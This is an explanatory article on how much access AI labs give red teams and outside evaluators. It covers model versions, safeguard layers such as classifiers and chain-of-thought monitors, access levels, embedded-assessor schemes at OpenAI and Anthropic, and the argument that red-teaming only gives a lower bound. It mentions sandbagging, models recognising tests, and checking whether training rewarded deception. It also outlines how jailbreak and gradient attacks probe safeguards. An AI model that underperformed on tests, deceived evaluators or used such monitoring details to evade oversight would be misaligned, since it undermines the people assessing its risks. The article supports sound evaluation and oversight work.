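# What red teams are allowed to see: model versions, training information and documentation in tests of frontier AI

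## What a red team is testing, and what a lab can show it

In AI red teaming, people attack an AI model or product to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use, such as a refusal that the lab has trained into the model, a filter around it, or a ban on an account. Frontier labs, the companies whose models are at or near the best available, red-team new models before release and often continue afterwards. Red teams can consist of lab staff or outsiders. OpenAI began red teaming with outsiders in 2022, on the image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). An outside evaluator is any person or body outside the lab that tests its models or reviews its evidence.

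"The model" is an imprecise term. A lab that announces one new model has usually made several versions of it, some more likely to help with harm than the one on sale. It has usually also added software to the version on sale, such as filters, that users never see. If the lab switches off a filter for the test, the red team cannot find weaknesses in it, but if the filter stays on, the team may never discover a dangerous capability that it blocks.

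### From training data to product

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a convenient example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of the steps from data to product. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards.

A language model is a network that takes in text and uses a huge set of numbers, the weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the lab runs the network over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. It saves copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is awkward to use and has had no training in refusal. The lab could give testers that checkpoint. Separately, it could give them an account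 of the training data. The card describes the data only briefly, as diverse datasets that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI uses this to train its models to reason at length before answering. The written reasoning is called the chain of thought, and labs often hide it from users. Post-training also teaches models to refuse requests. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse biological, chemical and cyber requests that break its policies, and to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. It also trained in a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can enable for accounts it regards as risky.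 A tester who meets only the standard boundary has therefore not tested the stricter one.

Labs also post-train in the opposite direction, to produce helpful-only models that answer every request, including harmful ones. They use these models to measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes helpful-only models as the product of post-training, and they can differ from the finished model in more than their refusals. For example, on a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a new helpful-only version scored 0.35.

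The lab then builds the product around the weights, starting with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of the conversation. The system prompt alone can change how the model responds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that safety instructions in the claude.ai app's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, compared with the programming interface (API) without a system prompt.

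The next layer consists of classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block harmful ones. For Astra, a fast classifier picks out messages that touch on the sensitive parts of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which reasons about them and decides whether to block them. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity and can hold back an answer partway through for a separate check. When Astra works with tools, another monitor follows its chain of thought and actions and can pause or end the conversation. The last layer is account enforcement. After a pattern of suspicious use, OpenAI may tighten the blocking on an account, restrict it or ban it. A tester with an exempt account and only an afternoon to test is unlikely to encounter this layer.

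The production configuration is the exact combination of model, settings, tools and safeguards that users receive, and one model can have several. In OpenAI's test for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a tier for verified defenders. A claim about whether Astra will write exploits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tier the tester had.

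### Four kinds of access

Black-box access only lets a tester send inputs and see outputs. Anyone who tries jailbreaks through a ChatGPT account has it. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities, classifier scores or the chain of thought. Four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards had grey-box access through a testing API, with feedback on what different stages of the safeguards had blocked.

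A tester with white-box access can inspect or change a model's weights and internal activity. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, has this access and can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss itself before release to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it.

Outside-the-box access means access to information about the model, including training data, methods, internal test results and deployment details. For Astra, OpenAI wrote three biological attack scenarios, each with its own pathogen and attacker, and tested its safeguards against them. It shared the details with a few trusted third parties but did not make them public.

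The term "outside-the-box access" comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. It is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box. In their table of techniques, a tester with full white-box access still cannot evaluate the training data or the lab's methods, because neither can be determined from the weights. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the lab's servers but cannot copy the weights.

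Other papers define these access levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class the raw chain of thought as black-box access and fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box, whereas in Casper and colleagues' table fine-tuning starts at de facto white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigating AI incidents, includes training data in white-box access. Readers of a test report can therefore learn very little from the label "grey-box" alone, and need a list of what testers could see and change.

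### Three things called "parameters"

Engineers often call the weights parameters, as Casper and colleagues do when they write about copying a system's parameters. A lab that gives someone the weights has given them the model itself.

The number of parameters is a single figure for the model's size, and a lab could disclose it without revealing any of the weights. Labs may still regard it as a trade secret, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who sees the probabilities of output tokens may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its architecture.

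Thirdly, people call the settings of a running model parameters. Temperature is the classic one. The network gives every candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in play, the first word of a refusal with score 2 and the first word of a harmful answer with score 0. At T = 1 the harmful answer begins 12% of the time. At T = 2 that becomes 27%, and at T = 0.5 it drops to 2%. The weights are identical in all three cases, and a tester who does not know the temperature cannot say what a count of failures would be for ordinary users.

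Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, is a newer setting of this kind. OpenAI found that Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in avoiding factual errors was especially large at low reasoning settings, so a comparison of two models at one setting may not hold at another.

### Two meanings of "documentation"

People who ask what documentation a red team received mean what the lab gave it to read. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI's instructions usually include a description of the model "to the extent appropriate", such as its known capabilities and limitations; a description of existing safeguards, where applicable; guidance on the interface; and the risks to concentrate on. But they use the heading "Documentation" for the records that testers write for the lab. These typically contain the prompt and the answer, the category of harm, a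 risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. OpenAI wants these records in a fixed format because it turns good attacks into automated tests for later models.

Testers report information to the lab, and the lab gives information to testers, but a campaign can involve a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a tester may carefully fill in hundreds of forms about a model that the lab has told them almost nothing about.

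A lab's documents also vary in how much detail they give. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, is public and covers the types and quantities of training data. The system card is also public, but OpenAI describes its chapter on safeguards as a summary of an internal report that contains further details, some of which could help attackers. A lab that says it gives testers "documentation" could mean any of these.

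### Who the testers are, and what they are for

Some red teamers are individual experts under contract. In 2023 OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network from people in fields including chemistry, child safety and linguistics, and did not require experience of AI. Members were paid, worked under non-disclosure agreements, and might work as little as five to ten hours a year. Specialist firms do longer and more technical work. For Astra, Irregular tested the model's hacking skills, and Gray Swan tested its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, files and other outside content. Non-profits also evaluate models before release, including SecureBio, which studies biological risk, and METR, which measures how far models can work on their own. So do government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier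 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits these two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Bug-bounty participants are members of the public or invited hackers who compete for prizes.

Lab staff usually see the most. OpenAI's internal red team could see Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which is available through external interfaces. The team now automates much of its attacking. One measured part of the campaign used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for the target model alone.

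These people do different jobs. Red teaming in the narrow sense tries to break a particular safeguard. Capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, so it depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get the model's best performance. SecureBio did both on Astra and treated refusals differently in each. When it measured knowledge of virology, it excluded the questions the model refused, and the model answered 57.8% of the rest correctly on one test. When it tested a safeguarded configuration, it counted the refusals. The configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. A high score indicates more risk in the first test and a better safeguard in the second, so neither can substitute for the other. Anthropic kept the two separate in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It judged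 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is a finding about capability and not about how well the safeguards hold.

A third job is to review the lab's evidence without rerunning the tests. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss because few outside bodies had the infrastructure to repeat its large fine-tuning experiments. Over several weeks, reviewers received records of the runs and details of the method, and sent back recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. Brundage and colleagues define verification as checking whether a specific claim is true, and reserve "audit" for work that combines verification and evaluation using deep, secure access to non-public information.

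Even within OpenAI, the use of the term "red teaming" has shifted. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues used it for an exercise in which scientists explored how well the o1 models could develop biological protocols. A year later, OpenAI described a similar exercise, in which experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, as "subject-matter expert probing" and stated that this differs from red teaming.

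### What the lab has to decide

For every campaign, the lab has to choose which version to test (an early checkpoint, a helpful-only model, or the one about to ship) and which safeguards to leave on. By default, OpenAI gives testers models and information that are meant to be public or ready for production, and gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it.

The interface a red team uses can change which safeguards it tests. For example, OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents does not cover Astra in its older Chat Completions API, which does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. Testers who use that API are attacking a product with different protections from the one in the ChatGPT app, whatever safeguards the campaign plan specifies.

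The information a lab shares also varies, from a paragraph of instructions to the lab's own test results and details of the training data. So does the time it allows. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, while the EU's code of practice sets twenty business days for most evaluations. A longer window can delay the release, and it can also be a problem for the testers, because the lab may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they examined.

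The last decision is what the testers may publish. Labs often have a redaction right, which lets them remove information from an evaluator's report under the contract. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published go further. They treat outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to get written approval before publishing research based on those outputs. Brundage and colleagues note that such terms are usually set in one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

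## How labs decide: their published procedures

A white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, dated 21 November 2024, describes how OpenAI makes these choices. It divides a red-teaming campaign, meaning a test with a defined scope, into four steps. First, OpenAI picks the areas to test and recruits testers for them. Second, it decides which versions of the model the testers will get. Third, it prepares the interfaces, instructions and guidance on writing up results. Finally, staff sort the testers' findings and build evaluations from them.

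OpenAI first asks what it does not yet know about the model and which threat models (accounts of who might harm whom, and how) matter. The answers shape whom it recruits. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it cared more about misinformation and bias. Its own staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the early test results and know how the model was developed. Outsiders can then broaden these priorities or make them more specific.

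This order makes sense, but outsiders start from a list that OpenAI drew up using information they may never see. If nobody at OpenAI suspects that the model has learned a skill, the company may not recruit anyone who could recognise it. OpenAI may also keep a test in-house when intellectual property or legal problems make outside testing impractical, in which case it doesn't have to decide what access to give outsiders for that test.

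### Choosing a version

Ahmad and colleagues list four types of access, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. They call safeguards "mitigations".

The earliest option is a model or snapshot without safeguards. Testing it can reveal new capabilities while they are still rudimentary, early enough to influence the first rounds of post-training. But a model without post-training is harder to use and less helpful, so it generally does not show everything the finished model will be able to do. It also behaves differently from the product. Because it is a non-standard model, OpenAI may not have it ready and may need to assign engineers to produce it.

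Helpful-only models don't fit well here, because OpenAI post-trains them and the complaint that models are clumsy and unhelpful applies much less to them. The white paper has no separate entry for them, though OpenAI now uses them for some of its most sensitive tests.

The next option is a model with some safeguards, for example one that OpenAI has trained to refuse but has not yet added filters to. Testers can attack the refusals and measure capabilities that post-training has added. Their results can still affect the design of the filters. But users will get a different version, so an attack that works on this one may fail against the product.

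When testers get a version with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system, they can attack the filters too. Ahmad and colleagues warn that even this version may lack policy enforcement and the systems that detect and respond to misuse. For example, a tester who sent 500 attacks from one unmonitored account would learn a good deal about the filters, but not whether OpenAI would have banned the account after the tenth attempt.

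Only the last option, the released product, fully represents what users receive, including tools and account enforcement. Its drawback is that testing happens after users already have access.

A lab therefore cannot get both a fully realistic test and an early warning from the same version, but it can test more than one. In 2025, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and CAISI built up an understanding of the system's architecture. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

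None of the four options includes access to the weights. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access might help with thorough elicitation and with interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. They maintain that the levels they list are enough to assess the risks relevant to deployment, but they report no experiment comparing them with deeper access.

### How an early version can mislead

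An early version can make a model look more dangerous than it will be at release. If testers find that it answers harmful requests and the lab then trains it to refuse them, the finding is out of date by release. Ahmad and colleagues give this as a reason for not always giving testers early versions.

Testing an early snapshot can also make the model look safer than it will be. Suppose a biologist asks a snapshot for help with a difficult laboratory protocol and gets a muddled answer. After further training, the model may give competent advice, and the biologist's reassuring report will then be wrong. This mistake is worse than a false alarm, which wastes time, because it can contribute to a decision to release the model.

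Both errors can occur in a single test, and they do not cancel out. The snapshot may be too willing to help but too unskilled to be much use, while the released model is skilled but usually refuses. The risk then depends on how easily someone can get round the refusals, which a test of the snapshot cannot measure.

The problem dates back to OpenAI's first outside capability tests. Before GPT-4 came out in 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested early versions for dangerous autonomous abilities. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes ARC's view that it would still need to run experiments on the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the launched model.

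### Instructions, interfaces and records

The level of detail in OpenAI's instructions to testers depends on the aim. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions. For more structured campaigns, it may specify the domains, the threat models and how to present findings.

OpenAI also decides how much description of the model is "appropriate". The contents listed by Ahmad and colleagues do not include training data, training methods or architecture, so a tester could receive everything on the list and still know nothing about how OpenAI made the model.

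OpenAI has given testers three kinds of interface. API access lets them write programs that send prompts in bulk. The consumer product, or its planned release version, comes closest to ordinary use. Specialised feedback platforms can show several answers to one prompt side by side, with set questions about them. The choice of interface affects who can take part, since the API requires some technical skill, and what testers try. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a chat window like ChatGPT's encourages exploration, whereas a data-labelling screen directs people to particular tasks and produces tidier data.

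After testers submit their records, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. In the DALL-E 3 campaign, open-ended testing exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many similar prompts from the testers' prompts, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each bad request.

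The fixed format of the records suits that process well, but is less suited to an attack that unfolds over a long conversation and involves several tools. Ahmad and colleagues concede that the records will have to change as models do more.

They also give two reasons for keeping access tight. A newly discovered jailbreak can help criminals if it leaks, and testers often have research or business interests, so early access to a model can give them an unfair head start. Both reasons support choosing testers carefully and controlling what they share, but they are weaker grounds for withholding details about the model from testers OpenAI has already chosen.

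### OpenAI's default rule

OpenAI's default rule for third-party assessments, published in November 2025, is that testers get public or production-ready material unless an evaluation "necessitates" more. Exceptions can include helpful-only models and non-public information, provided under strict security. Testers who want deeper access therefore have to show they need it, and OpenAI judges whether they have.

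OpenAI made many such exceptions for GPT-5. Outside organisations received early checkpoints and a selection of OpenAI's own test results, which showed them where capabilities had improved. Those testing biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without safeguards. Several others could read the chain of thought directly to look for sandbagging, in which a model that detects a test deliberately underperforms. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to store the testers' prompts or the model's answers. This protects evaluators whose questions are sensitive or would lose their value if a lab trained on them.

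Anthropic describes a similar routine on its Transparency Hub, in much less detail. It runs its own evaluations inside its own infrastructure, while outside evaluators work through the API, with no data retention when they are eligible. These security arrangements do not specify which checkpoint outside evaluators get or what they may read about it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In an essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described embedded evaluators as working inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that there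 were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

A month later it had a scheme with three tiers. NDTV, carrying a Reuters report, gives the terms:

| | What evaluators get | Who is in it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | A narrowly scoped investigation | SecureBio | Evaluators need Anthropic's approval |
| Second tier | More information | No evaluator named | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
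| Third tier | Employee-like access | METR | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio's investigation is a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also an evaluator, but Reuters does not assign it to a tier.

In the third tier, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR must keep the project separate internally, and even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's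 work.

METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, though accounts of the architecture restriction differ. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also based on Reuters, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. These accounts are compatible if Anthropic withholds architecture by default but makes exceptions, since there would be little to redact if METR never saw any of it.

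Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show such material to evaluators and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. Outside evaluators at the top tier can therefore learn unpublished details about training.

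The restriction on architecture may matter for safety as well as for competition. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, monitoring a model's chain of thought works best if the model has to do its long reasoning in text, and the architecture partly determines how much reasoning it can do without writing anything down.

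### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. The company named its first four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI decides what the four firms may see based on what it thinks each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors can receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the researchers responsible. As written, the list goes well beyond anything in the 2024 white paper, but none of the four firms is entitled to all of it.

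Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

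Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apollo can access relevant code and datasets, see the results of reinforcement-learning runs (including rewards and any available reasoning), and query intermediate checkpoints. Apollo could use these to check whether training rewarded deception, which is very hard to establish from a finished model's answers. The access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

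Many researchers thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had described. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

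Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found that OpenAI also concedes, in a footnote to the announcement, that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the footnote is OpenAI's own.) METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz argues that the programme is welcome, with credible assessors and worthwhile investigations, but still does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee does not normally need the company's permission for each colleague they talk to.

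### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

There is less evidence on the other large developers, and most of it concerns what they have allowed on particular occasions. Google and Meta took part in a METR exercise in early 2026, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, all four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chain of thought and review non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in its public report, but had no editorial control over the rest of it.

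METR's *Featured Research* page records only that xAI has provided access and tokens, without specifying which models or safeguards. Microsoft has published red-teaming guidance for customers of its Azure OpenAI service, and Google has published an account of its AI red team. Ahmad and colleagues cite both only as examples of published practice.

Google's and Meta's participation shows that they can give outsiders an internal model and its chain of thought, but it does not commit them to doing so for the next release.

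### What the procedures do not promise

OpenAI's white paper does not guarantee any tester a particular version. It lists options and states that the best design will vary with the model or system. This flexibility is reasonable, since requiring a helpful-only model for every tester would be pointless for someone testing account bans. But it would also allow a lab to give every outsider the finished product and a page of instructions while still following the published method.

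Neither the white paper nor the default rule sets a minimum testing time. Charnock and colleagues identify short testing time, limited model access and limited information as common problems that can make external evaluations less rigorous. There is also no commitment to repeat the tests if the model changes before release, and no stated way for a red teamer to appeal a decision to withhold information.

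Disclosing the test conditions is also optional. Ahmad and colleagues write that developers "might choose" to reveal which versions people tested and when. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the scope and limits of its access, which readers need to know to interpret its findings. A volunteer expert who tests a model through a chat window for five hours may not know the limits of their own access.

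The embedded schemes give much more access, but to very few people. Anthropic's highest tier contains one organisation, which still cannot see model architecture by default. OpenAI's four assessors have separate agreements that OpenAI can interpret narrowly. For red teamers who test safeguards in an ordinary campaign, access still depends on the older rules.

### A worked choice

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in six weeks. It has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests about biology and has built a new classifier to block harmful answers that get through. It wants to know how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether the safeguards hold, and whether its written case for release is sound. No single group of testers can answer all three questions, so the lab recruits three groups. Most of the choices in this example have precedents at OpenAI or Anthropic.

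| | Biologists | Attack specialists | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Helpful-only version of the latest checkpoint | Release candidate, then the released product | None by default; extra tests on request |
| Safeguards | Off | On, including account enforcement for some testers | Described in full |
| Interface | Chat window with side-by-side answers and a rating form | API and the consumer app | Secure reading room and interviews with staff |
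| Documents | Threat scenarios and known capabilities | Content policy and an outline of each safeguard | The risk assessment, all results behind it, and a record of changes |

The biologists are measuring capability, so they need a model that doesn't refuse their questions. OpenAI's expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 worked similarly, with experts scoring how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert. These testers need to know whether the helpful-only version is less capable than the one going on sale, but not how the classifier works. The lab can compare the two versions by giving them the same harmless biology questions, then tell the biologists the difference in scores.

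The attack specialists need to test the model with its safeguards on. The harder decision is whether to tell them which safeguard blocked each attempt. That feedback should help them find weak points faster, but a real attacker would not have it. The lab could give the feedback to half the team and let the others work from ordinary accounts, with the usual monitoring and bans. The first half would look for as many flaws as possible, and the second half's results would give a rough idea of how far an outsider might get in the same time.

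Reviewers mainly need documents. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risks from Claude Mythos 5.1, proposes that reviewers get at least all the non-public data that went into the judgement, and answers to follow-up questions. For the imaginary lab, this would include the biologists' raw scores and both the successful and the failed attacks. If the lab claims that the model lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge because the lab filtered the training data, the reviewers also need to see how the filter worked. They probably don't need to know how many layers the network has.

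The schedule can still undermine these arrangements. Suppose the attack specialists find 60 working attacks by the end of the fourth week, and the lab retrains its classifier in response. It replays the 60 prompts, and only 9 still work. The retraining has clearly helped, but the replay gives little indication of how many attacks exist against the new classifier, because nobody has yet tried to design one for it. To find out, the lab has to give the specialists the new version and several more days before release. It also has to tell the reviewers that the earlier results came from a different classifier.

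## The theoretical case: what each kind of access lets a tester conclude

The replay in the example above shows the lab that at least 9 working attacks exist, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the number. Every red team has this problem, and the theoretical arguments about access are largely about how much each kind of access can help with it.

### A red team finds a lower bound

Let X be everything anyone could do to a model, such as sending it a prompt, changing a setting or fine-tuning its weights. Let h(x) be the harm that follows from doing x, on some agreed scale. The model's worst behaviour is then W, the largest value of h(x) for any x in X. A red team tries a finite set of actions, T, so

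max h(x) over T ≤ W

The team's worst finding is a lower bound on W. More testing can raise the bound, but unless the team tries everything in X, it cannot show by search alone that the bound has reached W. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team that identifies no risks has not shown that the risks are low, especially if it had limited access or resources.

Now suppose that access A permits the tests T_A, and access B permits all of those and some others, so that T_A is a subset of T_B. Then

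max h(x) over T_A ≤ max h(x) over T_B ≤ W

The best result reachable under A therefore cannot exceed the best result reachable under B. Brundage and colleagues' access levels fit this logic because grey-box access includes black-box access and white-box access includes both. The logic fails if a lab swaps one model version for another. A team that gets a helpful-only model instead of the release candidate can run different tests, but it cannot test the release candidate.

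Information about a model, such as a description of its training data, differs from access because it doesn't let testers send any prompts they couldn't send before. It may change which prompts they choose, but they can also ignore it, so in theory it cannot make their best available testing strategy worse.

Limited time can cancel these advantages. For example, a team that has five days and can try 40 prompt-based attacks a day has time for 200. If it also gets the weights, it may spend three days trying to make a fine-tuning run work, which leaves time for only 80. The team would have done better to ignore the weights, but it could not have known that at the start.

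Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that documents are worth less in a short evaluation, because testers are unlikely to have time to use them. They also argue that richer information can partly make up for a short evaluation. Both can be true, since a two-page list of known weaknesses saves testers time, while a huge inventory of datasets takes time to read. Some documents exist purely to save time. Developers may spend weeks or months finding good settings for fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues point out that testers who receive the developer's code and settings don't have to repeat that work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness, the software through which the model uses tools (METR, 2026).

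### The argument against relying on black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* contains the best-known argument for deeper access. Its premise is that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Casper and colleagues conclude that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

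They add that black-box access hides the system's parts. If a request fails, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, and cannot study the filter separately. Problems are also harder for the developer to fix, because a list of bad outputs doesn't show which component caused them.

Another premise is that black-box results can mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their decisions.

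The most important tool that white-box access adds is the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. An attack algorithm can follow the gradient towards a failure instead of guessing. Some black-box methods estimate the gradient from large numbers of queries, but this is inefficient compared with computing it directly, as white-box testers can. White-box testers can also fine-tune the model to bring out dormant knowledge.

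This part of the argument is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. An algorithm can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so gradients are a less reliable guide to changing text. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that human-written prompts are among the most effective, but they argue that the two approaches find different failures. Black-box attacks often read like natural language, while gradient-based ones can look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. A team with both should therefore find more failures, even if neither method is better overall.

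Gradient-based attacks still only produce a lower bound. Testers would need to understand the model's internal workings to get evidence that a failure does not exist. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box testers could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but would have to keep looking for examples. White-box testers could train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

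White-box access makes an upper bound conceivable but doesn't supply one. If a classifier fails to find information in a model, the information may still be there, because the classifier may just be too weak to find it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had thoroughly analyzed only how networks perform simple tasks, and that scaling up these analyses was an open challenge.

The final premise is that outside-the-box access gives testers contextual information, which helps them design better tests, gives them clues about likely problems, and lets them trace a problem to its source. For example, testers who learn that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training data know which social biases to look for.

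Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access testers had in order to interpret an audit, and that audits requiring more scrutiny should have more access. The need for disclosure follows almost directly from the lower-bound argument. The recommendation to give more access also depends on the empirical question of whether real testers, with limited time and skill, find more when they have it.

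### Black-box access as the necessary minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask which kind of access an auditor must have. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the "skeleton" (the architecture without its weights) and the trained model.

They argue mainly that only the trained model provides evidence about the system itself. Developers can use the same data to produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the result also depends on the architecture, the settings and the learning algorithm. Knowing only the training procedure or the model's skeleton leaves similar gaps. An auditor who has read every document about a model but never queried it can therefore only guess at its behaviour.

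Around 2017, for example, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made Facebook justify or abandon the formula. But no auditor could have calculated from that weight how much misinformation users would see.

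Cen and Alur list several practical advantages of black-box access: it doesn't expose trade secrets, auditors can use it before release, the same test works on models with different architectures, and it is inexpensive to repeat. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so they go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Cen and Alur themselves include the match between audit evidence and deployed behaviour among the problems for future work.

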